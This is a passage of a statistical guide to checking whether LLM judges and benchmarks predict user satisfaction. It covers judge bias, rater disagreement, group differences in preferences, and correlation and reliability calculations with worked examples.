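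Hong and colleagues describe self-preference as a general problem, but Claude Opus 4.7 was an exception. It chose Claude's answers in only 10.6–41.2% of comparisons with other companies' models. The judge trained on thumbs ratings also showed no obvious self-preference. It came from Tencent's Hunyuan family but ranked Hunyuan 3 Preview tenth. A developer should check each judge for this bias and avoid using a model to compare its own family with others.

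A panel of LLM judges provides less evidence than its size suggests, because the judges share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that six leading judges provided about as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones on a common test of preferences. Adding five models with downloadable weights raised this to 3.8. Making a panel more varied therefore helps more than just making it larger, but agreement among the judges still doesn't show that users would agree.

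### Stories, emotional support and everyday questions

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) compared an LLM judge, Llama 3.3, with human readers on 200 short stories, half written by people and half by AI. The 115 readers gave 441 evaluations and rated the two sets about equally creative, with averages of 3.16 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI stories. Llama 3.3 gave every AI story 5 out of 5 for creativity, so its scores were no help in choosing between the five models that wrote them.

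The judge's scores for the human stories varied more but were little related to readers' scores, with rank correlations of 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Each story had only about two human ratings, which would lower the correlation even for a good judge. The small number of ratings can't explain the perfect scores the judge gave AI stories, although a newer judge might not give them.

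Other tests of creative writing give very different figures. In *LitBench* (2025), Fein, Russo and colleagues tested judges on 2,480 comparisons of stories from Reddit. The best prompted judge agreed with people 73% of the time, and the best trained ones 78%. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used 1,800 pairs of creative texts, and its 14 prompted judges averaged 53.9%, barely better than guessing.

The second test was harder because its makers had removed texts with factual or serious grammatical errors and tried to match the texts in each pair for length. Without those errors, a judge that usually succeeds by spotting the weaker text's mistakes has little evidence to use. Training may help, but it doesn't guarantee a good judge of writing. One trained judge reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese, while the best prompted judge reached 68.7% in English. However, two similar trained judges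 scored only 50–63%.

LLM judges can also mistake a correct reply for a comforting one. In *EmplifAI* (2026), a study of Japanese medical conversations, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave full marks to replies that were polite, accurate and constructive. Human raters, who paid more attention to whether a reply acknowledged the patient's feelings, disagreed with those scores.

Mukherjee and colleagues had three people and five LLM judges score the same 1,182 answers on several criteria. The answers were to questions about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages. The average correlation between a judge and a person was 0.42 for whether an answer met the task's verifiable requirements and 0.21 for whether its language was acceptable. These were 88% and 58% of the correlations between two people. The judges agreed with one another on language about as much as people did, so their agreement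 did not reveal that they were judging it differently from people.

### Where judges do well

In each of three studies, the judge did better on the more concrete criterion.

| Study | Measure | More concrete criterion | Less concrete criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Correlation with one person, as a share of that between two people | Meeting the task's requirements: 88% | Acceptable language: 58% |
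| *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* | Agreement on which text was better | Following instructions: 63.3% | Creative quality: 40.0% |
| Tutone and colleagues | Rank correlation on human-written stories | Elaboration: 0.31 | Surprise: 0.01 |

Even for stories, an automated judge can be reliable about well-defined features. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) tested a judge on features such as completeness, genre and tone in 100 stories. The judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time, and people agreed with each other 91.6% of the time.

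Judges are also good at catching obvious failures. In Han and colleagues' study of interviews, the judge and the human raters both ranked Command R+ and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the bottom two, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often stopped mid-sentence. Among the other three models, the one the judge ranked first came second with the human raters. The researchers recommend using judges to eliminate weak models and people to choose among the rest. This is a sensible precaution, but the study covered only five models, which is too few to prove that the method works.

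More surprisingly, LLM judges have also done well at assessing emotional support. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had experts and LLMs assess 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Median agreement beyond chance was 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts, and 0.58 between pairs of experts. Experts agreed well on whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more (0.69) but poorly on whether a reply showed understanding of that person's feelings (0.29). The LLM judge tended to be more reliable on the questions where experts agreed more.

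This comparison slightly favors the judge, because it was compared with the median of three experts, while each expert was compared with one colleague. A median is easier to match because it smooths out individual quirks. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared judges with the average of three people instead of one person at a time, the correlation on task requirements rose from 0.42 to 0.52, which would put the judges above the correlation of 0.47 between two people.

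*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) is more favourable, concluding from a review of earlier studies that well-prompted LLM judges agree with people on subjective work at least as well as people agree with each other. In one 2023 study it cites, GPT-4 matched the human consensus more often than individual raters did. Matching the consensus is useful for predicting average satisfaction, but less useful for predicting the satisfaction of a user with unusual tastes.

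Agreement also depends on which people the developer asks. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the ratings of three experts and 0.04 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers agreed with each other fairly well, so they weren't clicking at random, but their ratings hardly distinguished between the systems that wrote the summaries. A judge that agrees with experts may therefore predict user satisfaction poorly, and the only way to find out is to compare its scores with ratings from the users it is supposed to represent.

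## Handling users who disagree about the same answer

Suppose ten users rate two answers on a five-point scale. All ten give the first answer 3. Five of them give the second answer 1, and the other five give it 5. Both answers average 3.

An LLM judge that predicts 3 stars for each answer matches both average ratings. Its prediction matches every user's rating of the first answer but is two stars off for every user's rating of the second, which half of users rated 5 and half rated 1. The two answers also need different fixes. The first is mediocre for everyone, so the developer needs a better one. The second already works very well for half of users. If the developer could identify those users and show everyone else the first answer, the average rating would rise to 4 without any change to either answer.

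Tailoring the answer to different users only works if they really want different things. If the five low ratings came from people who misread the request or clicked carelessly, those ratings don't reflect a preference that a tailored answer could meet.

### Why people disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several annotators judged the same pairs of answers. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref (four annotators per pair) and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 (three to five). These figures leave out pairs where no annotator had more than a slight preference.

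The researchers then read samples of the disagreements and labelled the likely causes, often more than one per pair. The table lists the most common causes that appeared in both datasets.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift |
| Layout | 20% | 32% | A numbered list or headed sections on two styles of hot pot |
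| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one model introduces itself and the other shows a command prompt |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% | One annotator misses a mistake, or minds it less |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | A simpler or more technical account of Schrödinger's cat |

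Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences or underspecified requests influenced more than 75% of disagreements, and that treating disagreement as simple noise is a mistake. But they inferred the causes from the answers, without asking the annotators. An annotator who picked a short answer over a long one at random would leave the same evidence as one who dislikes long answers.

Users can also disagree a lot because each person's judgments vary randomly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons, and "slightly better" votes were especially likely to change.

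Ignoring ties, we would expect that consistency if each vote had an 80% chance of matching the person's settled preference, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Four people with identical preferences would then all pick the same answer 41% of the time (0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴) and disagree on the other 59% of pairs, which is more than the 39% Zhang and colleagues found in MultiPref. MultiPref's annotators may have been more consistent than this, but their disagreement rate alone doesn't show that people's tastes differ.

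Better evidence comes from pairs where some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. These pairs made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2, and probably few of them are due to annotators wavering between two similar answers.

### Telling the causes apart

A developer can learn more by asking some people to rate the same answer again after a few days, and by asking them a question or two about their rating.

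| Cause | When the same person rates again | A useful follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Taste or values | The rating mostly stays the same | "What would have made this a 5?" Users ask for different things |
| Ambiguous request | It changes if the developer clarifies the request | "What was this person asking for?" Raters describe different tasks |
| Unclear rating instructions | It changes if the developer clarifies the instructions | "What did you take 3 stars to mean?" Raters give different definitions |
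| Carelessness | It often changes for no reason | "Why did you give this rating?" The reason doesn't fit the answer |

Repeat ratings won't identify someone who gives everything five stars, because that person is perfectly consistent, but catch items will. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) included pairs of identical answers among those its annotators rated for similarity. The annotators gave these pairs the maximum score in 46 of 48 ratings, so not many of them can have been clicking blindly.

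The annotators also rated some ordinary pairs twice, with the order of the answers reversed. They repeated their exact rating in 19 of 24 cases for similarity of meaning and 18 of 24 for similarity of form. Yet they agreed with each other less about meaning than about form. Different ideas of what counts as the same meaning are a more likely cause than carelessness, because individuals were about as consistent in rating meaning as in rating form. Clearer instructions might have reduced the disagreement.

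Ambiguous requests are mainly a problem when outsiders do the rating. *Search Arena* (2025) compared three experts' preferences with the votes of the users who had written the requests. Excluding ties, experts and users agreed 68% of the time in a sample of 100, where guessing would give 50%. The paper points out that only the user knows the intent behind a request. A developer could test how much this matters by showing the experts the user's one-sentence explanation of the request. If agreement rises, ambiguity caused some of the disagreement.

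An error that some raters missed needs different treatment. The developer should point out the error to those raters and ask them to rate the answer again. If a user's rating drops from 5 to 1, the first rating was based on a false belief. A user who still likes the answer has shown what they prioritize.

### When one person finds two ratings defensible

Unclear instructions can also leave a single rater undecided. Someone who has to say whether a sarcastic reply is rude may think "yes" and "no" are both reasonable, depending on what counts as rude. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy (*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, 2025). Most rating forms accept only one answer, so they don't record that the rater also found the other acceptable.

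They call the ratings that a person finds defensible a response set. A yes-or-no question has three: only yes, only no, and both. If *f* is the probability that someone who accepts both picks "yes" when forced to choose, then

share who pick yes = share who accept only yes + *f* × share who accept both,

share who accept yes = share who accept only yes + share who accept both.

Suppose 20% of raters accept only yes, 50% accept only no, and 30% accept both and choose between them at random. Then 35% pick yes, although 50% accept it. If 35% accepted only yes and the other 65% accepted only no, 35% would again pick yes. Both groups of raters produce the same forced choices, so no analysis of those choices can tell them apart. Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can recover which answers raters accept from forced choices only if the form has a separate option for each set of acceptable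 answers, such as a clearly defined "maybe" for people who accept both.

This can lead a developer to choose the wrong LLM judge. In an invented example, the question is whether each of 100 replies is rude.

| | 20 replies | 50 replies | 30 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: all defensible ratings | rude | not rude | either |
| People: forced choice | rude | not rude | not rude |
| Judge A: all defensible ratings | rude | not rude | either |
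| Judge A: forced choice | rude | not rude | rude |
| Judge B: all defensible ratings | rude | not rude | not rude |
| Judge B: forced choice | rude | not rude | not rude |

Judge B does better on the usual test, because its forced choices match people's on all 100 replies and judge A's match on 70. But judge A is better if the developer wants to hide every reply that people could reasonably call rude, because its full ratings identify all 50 such replies, while judge B's miss 30.

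Guerdan and colleagues tested eight LLM judges, now outdated, on 11 rating tasks. On a task about toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and Mistral Small seventh when the judges were ranked by agreement with people's forced choices. When they were ranked by agreement with response sets instead, Mistral Small came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were.

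The human response sets in this comparison were partly hypothetical. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers assumed a range of rates at which someone who picked one option would also have accepted the other. When the rate was below about 20–30%, the best forced-choice measure, which compares the whole distribution of ratings, did nearly as well as response sets. The study therefore shows that using forced choices can lead to selecting a bad judge, but not how often this happens with real raters.

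Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding an option for people who accept both ratings or, if that isn't possible, letting people tick every rating they find reasonable. The developer then compares how often people accept each rating with how often the judge does. If people's rates are 0.5 for yes and 0.8 for no, and the judge's are 0.4 and 0.8, the squared error is 0.1² + 0² = 0.01. The developer picks the judge with the lowest average error. A developer who already has a large set of forced choices can collect both kinds of response for a small sample and use it to correct the rest. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, a sample of 100 items worked almost as well as full data.

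The method also works for star ratings. If one user gives an answer 3 stars and another gives it 4, both may think either rating would be fair, in which case they never disagreed. Ticking several ratings takes more thought than picking one, so a developer might ask only some users to do it.

### Do age, politics or nationality matter?

When users' tastes do differ, the differences may follow groups that a developer can identify. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people born in 75 countries talk to 21 models in late 2023. The researchers encouraged many of them to raise personal values or controversial subjects, where disagreement was most likely. Participants rated answers on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

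The rankings changed with participants' location. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral-7B was seven places higher in Africa, LLaMA-7B was seven places lower in Asia, and PaLM 2 was four places lower in the US. Some of this is probably noise, since with 21 models and several regions, a few big moves would occur by chance. The UK and US samples had at least 300 people each, which left at most about 900 for the rest of the world, and Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from random samples of 100 people varied considerably.

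Their other experiment shows more directly how an average can hide a worse result for one group. They simulated letting 100 people choose a model for everyone, based on its average rating. When all 100 were white, the whole US sample tended to rate the chosen models higher on average than when the 100 were representative, but non-white participants were worse off. A developer looking only at the overall average would have seen an improvement.

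Kirk and colleagues caution that ratings on a slider are hard to compare between people. If one person gives two answers 90 and 70 and another gives the same answers 70 and 50, they disagree about both numbers but agree about which answer is better and by how much. Subtracting each person's own average turns both pairs into +10 and −10. This is reasonable if the two people rated similar answers, but if one of them got worse answers, it also hides that difference in quality.

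A much larger study by Prolific used preference votes, which avoid differences in how people use a rating scale. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, for which 23,404 people in the UK and US compared 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same series of at least three messages to two anonymous models.

To estimate group differences, they gave each model an overall strength and an adjustment for every group:

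strength for a user = overall strength + (age adjustment + ethnicity adjustment + politics adjustment) / √3.

The program pulls the adjustments towards zero unless the votes support them. If a model wins eight of its ten votes from one group, its adjustment for that group will be much smaller than those ten votes would suggest. This method, partial pooling, makes false differences between groups less likely.

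On average, a model's rank in an age group was 2.8 places from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among 18- to 34-year-olds in the UK and tenth among people aged 55 and over. In the US it fell from first to fifth. Petrova and colleagues found that many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so these average shifts are partly noise. But noise affects all three comparisons, and the shift is still largest for age.

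These differences may come from what people asked about rather than from their tastes. If older users asked more health questions and Magistral Medium answered them poorly, it would drop in their ranking even if younger users would have rejected the same answers. Comparing age groups on the same kinds of request would separate the two explanations. The distinction matters because better health answers would help everyone, while a difference in taste calls for different answers to the same question.

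Most preference data doesn't allow such a check. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) used about 136,000 votes from Arena, and the only information about voters' groups was the language of their requests. A benchmark that matches the Arena ranking may therefore match the preferences of some age groups but not others, and no one could tell.

### How different are individual rankings?

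Users within a group can still differ. Gârbacea and colleagues limited their individual rankings to the 115 of 13,383 Arena users who had voted at least 25 times.

The average correlation with the overall ranking was 0.04 when they used the Bradley–Terry model and 0.43 when they used Elo, a rating system from chess. In Elo, every model starts with 1,000 points and the winner of each vote takes points from the loser:

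points gained = 32 × (1 − 1 / (1 + 10^((loser's rating − winner's rating) / 400))).

A model earns 16 Elo points for beating an equally rated model and more for beating a higher-rated one. For each user, the researchers compared only the models that user had encountered. Individual users' Elo correlations ranged from −0.32 to 0.90.

To see how much of this could be noise, suppose all 115 users had exactly the same preferences. For the average user, who saw each model about six times, the chance error in a win rate is about √(0.25/6), or 20 percentage points. If the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the expected correlation between this user's win rates and the true ones is

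15 / √(15² + 20²) = 0.60.

For a user with 25 votes, it falls to 0.43. A few very active users raise the average number of votes, so most users probably fall between these two figures. If the true win rates varied more, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the figures would be 0.71 and 0.53. Noise alone could therefore explain most of the gap between 0.43 and a perfect correlation. Real differences between users could explain some of it, but perhaps not much.

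The Bradley–Terry result is only 0.04, probably because the method fails on so few votes. For example, a model that wins all three of its comparisons has no finite best estimate of its strength. Gârbacea and colleagues instead take 0.04 as more revealing than the Elo result of 0.43, and suggest that Elo hides differences by smoothing users' rankings towards the overall one. But each user's Elo ratings start out equal and use only that user's votes, so they contain no information about the overall ranking. If users' preferences were unrelated to the overall ranking, their Elo rankings would not have correlated with it at 0.43.

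Their significance tests compare the correlations with zero, which doesn't show whether users differ from one another. A better test would shuffle the votes among the 115 users, keeping the number of votes per user the same, and recalculate the correlations. If the average were still about 0.43, there would be no evidence of individual preferences.

Gârbacea and colleagues also predicted users' rankings from the topics and writing style of their requests. This gave 35% less error for Elo and 12% less for Bradley–Terry than predicting the average ranking for everyone. But they measured the improvement on the same 18 users they had used to choose the design of each prediction program, so the gains would probably be smaller for new users.

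### What to report

| Report | Data needed | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Average | One rating from each of many users | Choosing one model for everyone |
| Distribution | The same ratings | Finding answers that some users love and others hate |
| Results by group | Enough ratings from every group | Checking whether a change leaves some users worse off |
| Prediction for each user | Many ratings per user, or from similar users | Choosing a model or style for one person |

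The average is a sensible summary if everyone has to use the same model and one user's gain makes up for another's equal loss. Those conditions may not hold for a product that people can leave. If five of ten users rate an answer 1, the product could lose those five, whereas it might lose none if all ten rate the answer 3.

Developers should always report the distribution of ratings as well, since doing so takes almost no extra work. They can also use it to test an LLM judge more strictly, by having the judge predict the share of users who will give each number of stars. Ordinary judges are poor at recognizing disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that divided annotators, and in 73.1% of those where annotators agreed on a winner. The judge also gave higher scores to answers that covered several interpretations of an ambiguous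 request (8.48 out of 10) than to those that asked the user to clarify (6.94), although both approaches are reasonable.

Training small models to predict a range of scores for each answer worked better. The score for identifying pairs of answers that people disagreed about in MultiPref rose from 0.46 to 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, without reducing accuracy in predicting which answer people preferred. This is still too weak to replace asking several people.

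Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive requests from general benchmarks that use LLM judges. This makes sense for a benchmark of general capability, but a benchmark that claims to track satisfaction would lose many of the requests on which users' opinions matter most. Removing them could also raise the agreement between scores and ratings without making the judge any better. Reporting results for divisive requests separately avoids both problems.

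Results by group need more data than developers may expect. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, the difference between the averages of two groups of 100 has a margin of error of about a third of a star. Ten groups have 45 such differences, and about two would look significant by chance. Developers should choose the groups before seeing the results, and use partial pooling when some groups are small.

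Predictions for individual users could help the most, but few users provide enough data. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that Arena's early dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Matching answers to requests and users may still help. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), differences between models' average scores accounted for only 9% of the variation in the scores of answers to Arena requests. The other 91% includes random error and differences between requests, as well as differences in taste.

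A developer can find out how much of this disagreement is predictable by hiding some of each user's ratings and trying to predict them from the rest. If half of users rate an answer 1 and half rate it 5, predicting the average misses by two stars every time. A method that predicted the right rating for 80% of those users, and the opposite rating for the others, would miss by 0.8 stars on average. If the method can't beat the average on the hidden ratings, the developer should go back to reporting the distribution.

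## Calculating agreement between scores and ratings

A developer who has user ratings and automated scores for the same answers usually summarizes how well they match with a single number, a correlation coefficient. Software does the calculation, so mistakes tend to come from using the wrong data points or reading too much into the result.

### Pearson and rank correlations

The Pearson correlation measures how closely a set of points fits a straight line. For benchmark scores *x* and satisfaction ratings *y*, it is

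*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²),

where *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages and Σ means adding up over all the data points. The top of the fraction is large and positive when points with above-average scores also tend to have above-average ratings. Dividing by the bottom keeps the result between −1 and 1, whatever scales the two measures use.

Suppose four models score 5, 6, 7 and 10 on a benchmark and get average ratings of 3.0, 3.6, 3.8 and 3.9 stars. The Pearson correlation is 0.80. It is below 1 because the jump from 7 to 10 on the benchmark adds only a tenth of a star. But both measures put the models in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. A developer who only wants to pick the best model needs only the order to be right.

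Spearman's rank correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Kendall's counts pairs:

*τ* = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Han and Kim used Kendall's tau to compare how LLM judges and Arena voters ranked nine models. Claude Haiku 4.5's correlation of 0.89 means that it ordered 34 of the 36 pairs of models as the voters did. GPT-6 Luna's correlation of 0.17 means that it matched the voters on 21 pairs, while guessing would match about 18.

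Five-point ratings produce many ties, which complicate rank correlations and can make the result depend heavily on small choices about how to handle the ratings. In one comparison, *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.49 between a judge and human raters using median ratings, and 0.60 using means. A developer should choose the method before seeing which one gives the higher correlation.

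#### Correlation is not agreement

If a judge scores every answer two points too high, its scores still correlate perfectly with the correct ones. The error doesn't matter for ranking models, but it does matter if the developer wants to announce that 80% of users are satisfied.

Cohen's kappa measures whether two raters give the same verdict, after allowing for luck:

*κ* = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

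If users like 90% of answers and a judge passes 90% of them at random, the two will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). This agreement is all due to chance, so kappa is 0. If they agree 91% of the time with the same 90% rates, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 LLM judges for both correlation and agreement with human ratings. Of these, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80. Only 27 of those 36 also passed the agreement test, which used kappa to compare how well the judges agreed with people to how well people agreed with each other.

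### How averages hide individual conversations

The invented data below covers three intents, with four conversations for each. The first number in each pair is the judge's score out of 10, and the second is the user's star rating.

| Intent | Conversation 1 | Conversation 2 | Conversation 3 | Conversation 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 5, 3★ | 5, 5★ | 9, 3★ | 9, 5★ | 7, 4.0★ |
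| Advice | 4, 2★ | 4, 5★ | 8, 2★ | 8, 5★ | 6, 3.5★ |
| Leisure | 3, 2★ | 3, 4★ | 7, 2★ | 7, 4★ | 5, 3.0★ |

The three averages lie on a straight line, so the correlation across intents is 1. Across the twelve conversations it is 0.12. Within any one intent it is 0, because users whose conversations scored high were no more likely to be happy than users whose conversations scored low. The judge's scores reflect only that factual questions go better than leisure requests.

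Most of the variation in the ratings comes from differences between users. Averaging the four conversations cancels those differences and leaves only the small difference between intents. Statisticians call a correlation between group averages an ecological correlation, and assuming it also holds for individuals is called the ecological fallacy.

When several models answer the same requests, there is another choice to make. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) sets out the two usual formulas. For a system-level correlation, researchers average each model's scores over all the requests and correlate the averages. For a sample-level correlation, they correlate scores with ratings across the models separately for each request, then average the results:

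sample-level *r* = (*r* for request 1 + *r* for request 2 + … + *r* for request *n*) / *n*.

The sample-level version is harder to pass because lower scores and ratings for every model on a difficult request no longer count as agreement. It also needs ratings of several models' answers to the same request, which ordinary product feedback rarely includes.

Wang and colleagues reported a system-level correlation of 0.94 for URS. Their 0.95 is a correlation across intents, which they calculated after averaging over models.

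### Recalculating the URS correlations

The URS averages have a correlation of 0.89 with a label that is 1 for objective intents and 0 for subjective ones. This is calculated from the ten models' average scores, which were 7.49 for text work, 7.27 for professional problems and 7.24 for factual questions (the objective intents), and 6.94 for advice, 6.78 for creative ideas and 6.49 for leisure (the subjective ones).

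The average score is 7.035, and the objective intents are above it by 0.455, 0.235 and 0.205. The subjective ones are below it by 0.095, 0.255 and 0.545. Every label is 0.5 from the average label, so the top of Pearson's fraction is 0.5 × (0.895 + 0.895) = 0.895. The squared differences add up to 0.675 for the scores and 1.5 for the labels, and

*r* = 0.895 / √(0.675 × 1.5) = 0.89.

Users rated all three objective intents above all three subjective ones, as the judge did. If satisfaction ratings were unrelated to the benchmark scores, the same three intents would rank highest one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three intents from six.

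In the table of URS scores, a closer fit to the average pattern across intents is not a sign of a better model. The six scores of Deepseek-chat, which came last, have a correlation of 0.97 with the ten-model averages. The correlation is only 0.60 for GPT-4o, which came first, largely because it did relatively poorly on text work.

#### A confidence interval for 0.95

A 95% confidence interval shows how far a correlation might be from the one that much more data would give. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, an estimate of 0.95 has far more room to be too high than too low. Fisher's method deals with this by stretching the scale before adding a margin of error:

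1. Convert the correlation with *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)). For 0.95, this is ½ ln 39 = 1.83.
2. Calculate the standard error, 1 / √(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of data points. For six intents, it is 1 / √3 = 0.58.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 0.70 to 2.96.
4. Convert back with *r* = (e^(2*z*) − 1) / (e^(2*z*) + 1). The interval is 0.60 to 0.99.

For the correlation of 0.94 across ten models, *z* is 1.74 and the standard error is 0.38, so the interval is 0.76 to 0.99. With 30 models, the same correlation would have an interval of 0.88 to 0.97.

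The method assumes that the data points are independent random draws from a larger population in which the two measures together follow a bell-shaped distribution. The six intents meet neither assumption, because Wang and colleagues chose them as a complete list and the intents' averages fall into two clusters. The lower limit of 0.60 is therefore only approximate.

The ten models fit the assumptions somewhat better, although two of them came from the same company. Their strengths are also less certain than they would be with all 400 comparisons, because annotators said they didn't know enough to choose in 50 of them. That leaves about 70 appearances per model, and Fisher's method doesn't separate the resulting noise from real disagreement.

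Wang and colleagues' survey could support a different interval. A developer could draw 420 respondents at random from the original 420, allowing repeats, recalculate the correlation, and do this a few thousand times. This procedure, called bootstrapping, shows whether other users would have rated the same six intents similarly. With so many respondents, the resulting interval might be quite narrow, but it wouldn't show whether the correlation holds for other intents. Bootstrapping the six intents instead wouldn't solve this problem. In simulations reported in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), bootstrapped intervals for averages were usually too narrow with fewer than 100 data points.

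Wide intervals are common in this kind of work. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) describes earlier research that found them for automated scores of summaries. It also notes that developers have validated their metrics on different tasks, with different correlation measures and numbers of human judgements. A benchmark with a reported correlation of 0.95 may therefore be no better validated than one with 0.80.

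Few data points also make it hard to tell what kind of errors a judge makes. Han and Kim simulated judges that disagreed with voters as often as the real ones did, but at random. The rank correlations of all five real judges were within the range the simulations produced, so the rankings of nine models couldn't show whether a judge was consistently biased towards some of them or just erred at random.

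### How unreliable ratings limit a correlation

Because no judge can predict the random part of a rating, reliability sets a limit on the correlation. Expressed as a number, reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that would repeat, and

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scores × reliability of ratings).

If the reliability of single ratings is 0.5 and that of the judge's scores is 0.8, the highest correlation to expect between them is √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.63. A developer who gets 0.55 under these conditions has an excellent judge, though 0.55 looks mediocre on its own.

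Averaging several ratings of each answer raises the limit, because random errors partly cancel. If one rating has reliability *R*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* ratings:

reliability of the average = *kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*).

With the judge's reliability still at 0.8, the results are as follows.

| Ratings per answer | Reliability of their average | Highest correlation to expect | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.70 |
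|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few ratings. After that, the judge's inconsistency limits the correlation, so averaging its scores over several runs on each answer will help more than collecting more ratings.

*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) shows how to estimate the limit from a single set of ratings, even when some answers have more ratings than others. The developer calculates the variance of the answers' average ratings, then subtracts the part that comes from raters disagreeing about the same answer (the average squared standard error). If the variance is 0.50 and the average squared standard error is 0.20, the limit for a perfectly consistent judge is √(0.30 / 0.50) = 0.77. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three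 ratings each. To check the method, Cumlin split the people who had rated 1,349 films into two halves. The method predicted a correlation of 0.73 between the halves' average ratings, and the actual correlation was also 0.73.

*Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives a limit of the same form and concludes that a scoring method close to the limit probably has little room to improve, even if the correlation is well below 1. More work on the judge would then be wasted until someone collects better ratings.

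These formulas assume that the errors in the scores and in the ratings are unrelated, which is a weakness when the ratings measure satisfaction. Shared errors, such as overrating answers that sound confident, can push the observed correlation above the true one.

Averaging also assumes that each extra rating measures the same thing. Adding nine strangers' ratings of the cat's name makes the average steadier without making it a better measure of what the owner thought. To find out how reliable users' own ratings are, the developer has to ask the same users again. If that reliability were 0.5, the correlation of 0.28 between the best evaluator and URS users' ratings of single conversations would rise to about 0.40 after correcting for noise in the ratings. Noise would then explain less than half of the gap.

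High reliability doesn't show that the ratings are the right ones to use. Narayanan's judge failed to predict the crowdworkers' ratings, but as a panel the crowdworkers were no less reliable than the experts. For coherence, their average ratings had a reliability of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the experts. Correcting for noise raises the judge's correlation with the experts on coherence from 0.57 to 0.64 and leaves its correlation with the crowdworkers at 0.03. Narayanan also suggests checking how much of the variation in ratings depends on which system wrote the summary. That share was 18–34% for the experts, depending on the criterion, and about 1% for the crowdworkers, no more than chance would produce.

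### Narrow ranges of quality

A correlation also depends on how much the models or answers differ in quality. For example, a judge's scores might have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point out of 10, while the ratings have no noise. If the models' true quality has a standard deviation of 2 points, the correlation is 2 / √(2² + 1²) = 0.89. If the developer tests only good models, with a standard deviation of half a point, the correlation is 0.5 / √(0.5² + 1²) = 0.45, even though the judge's errors are just as large.

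Developers can easily make a benchmark look valid by including models of varying quality in the comparison. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), which is about search systems, notes that adding such systems can inflate the correlation even if the judge can't separate the best ones. Anyone choosing a model today is comparing a few strong candidates, so a correlation that includes several weak or obsolete models isn't much help. It is better to report how often users prefer the higher-scoring model when two models' scores are close.

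The same thing happens to ratings when most users are fairly happy. In Chen and colleagues' coding study, the average rating was 4.07 out of 5 stars, which leaves little room for a good session to stand out.

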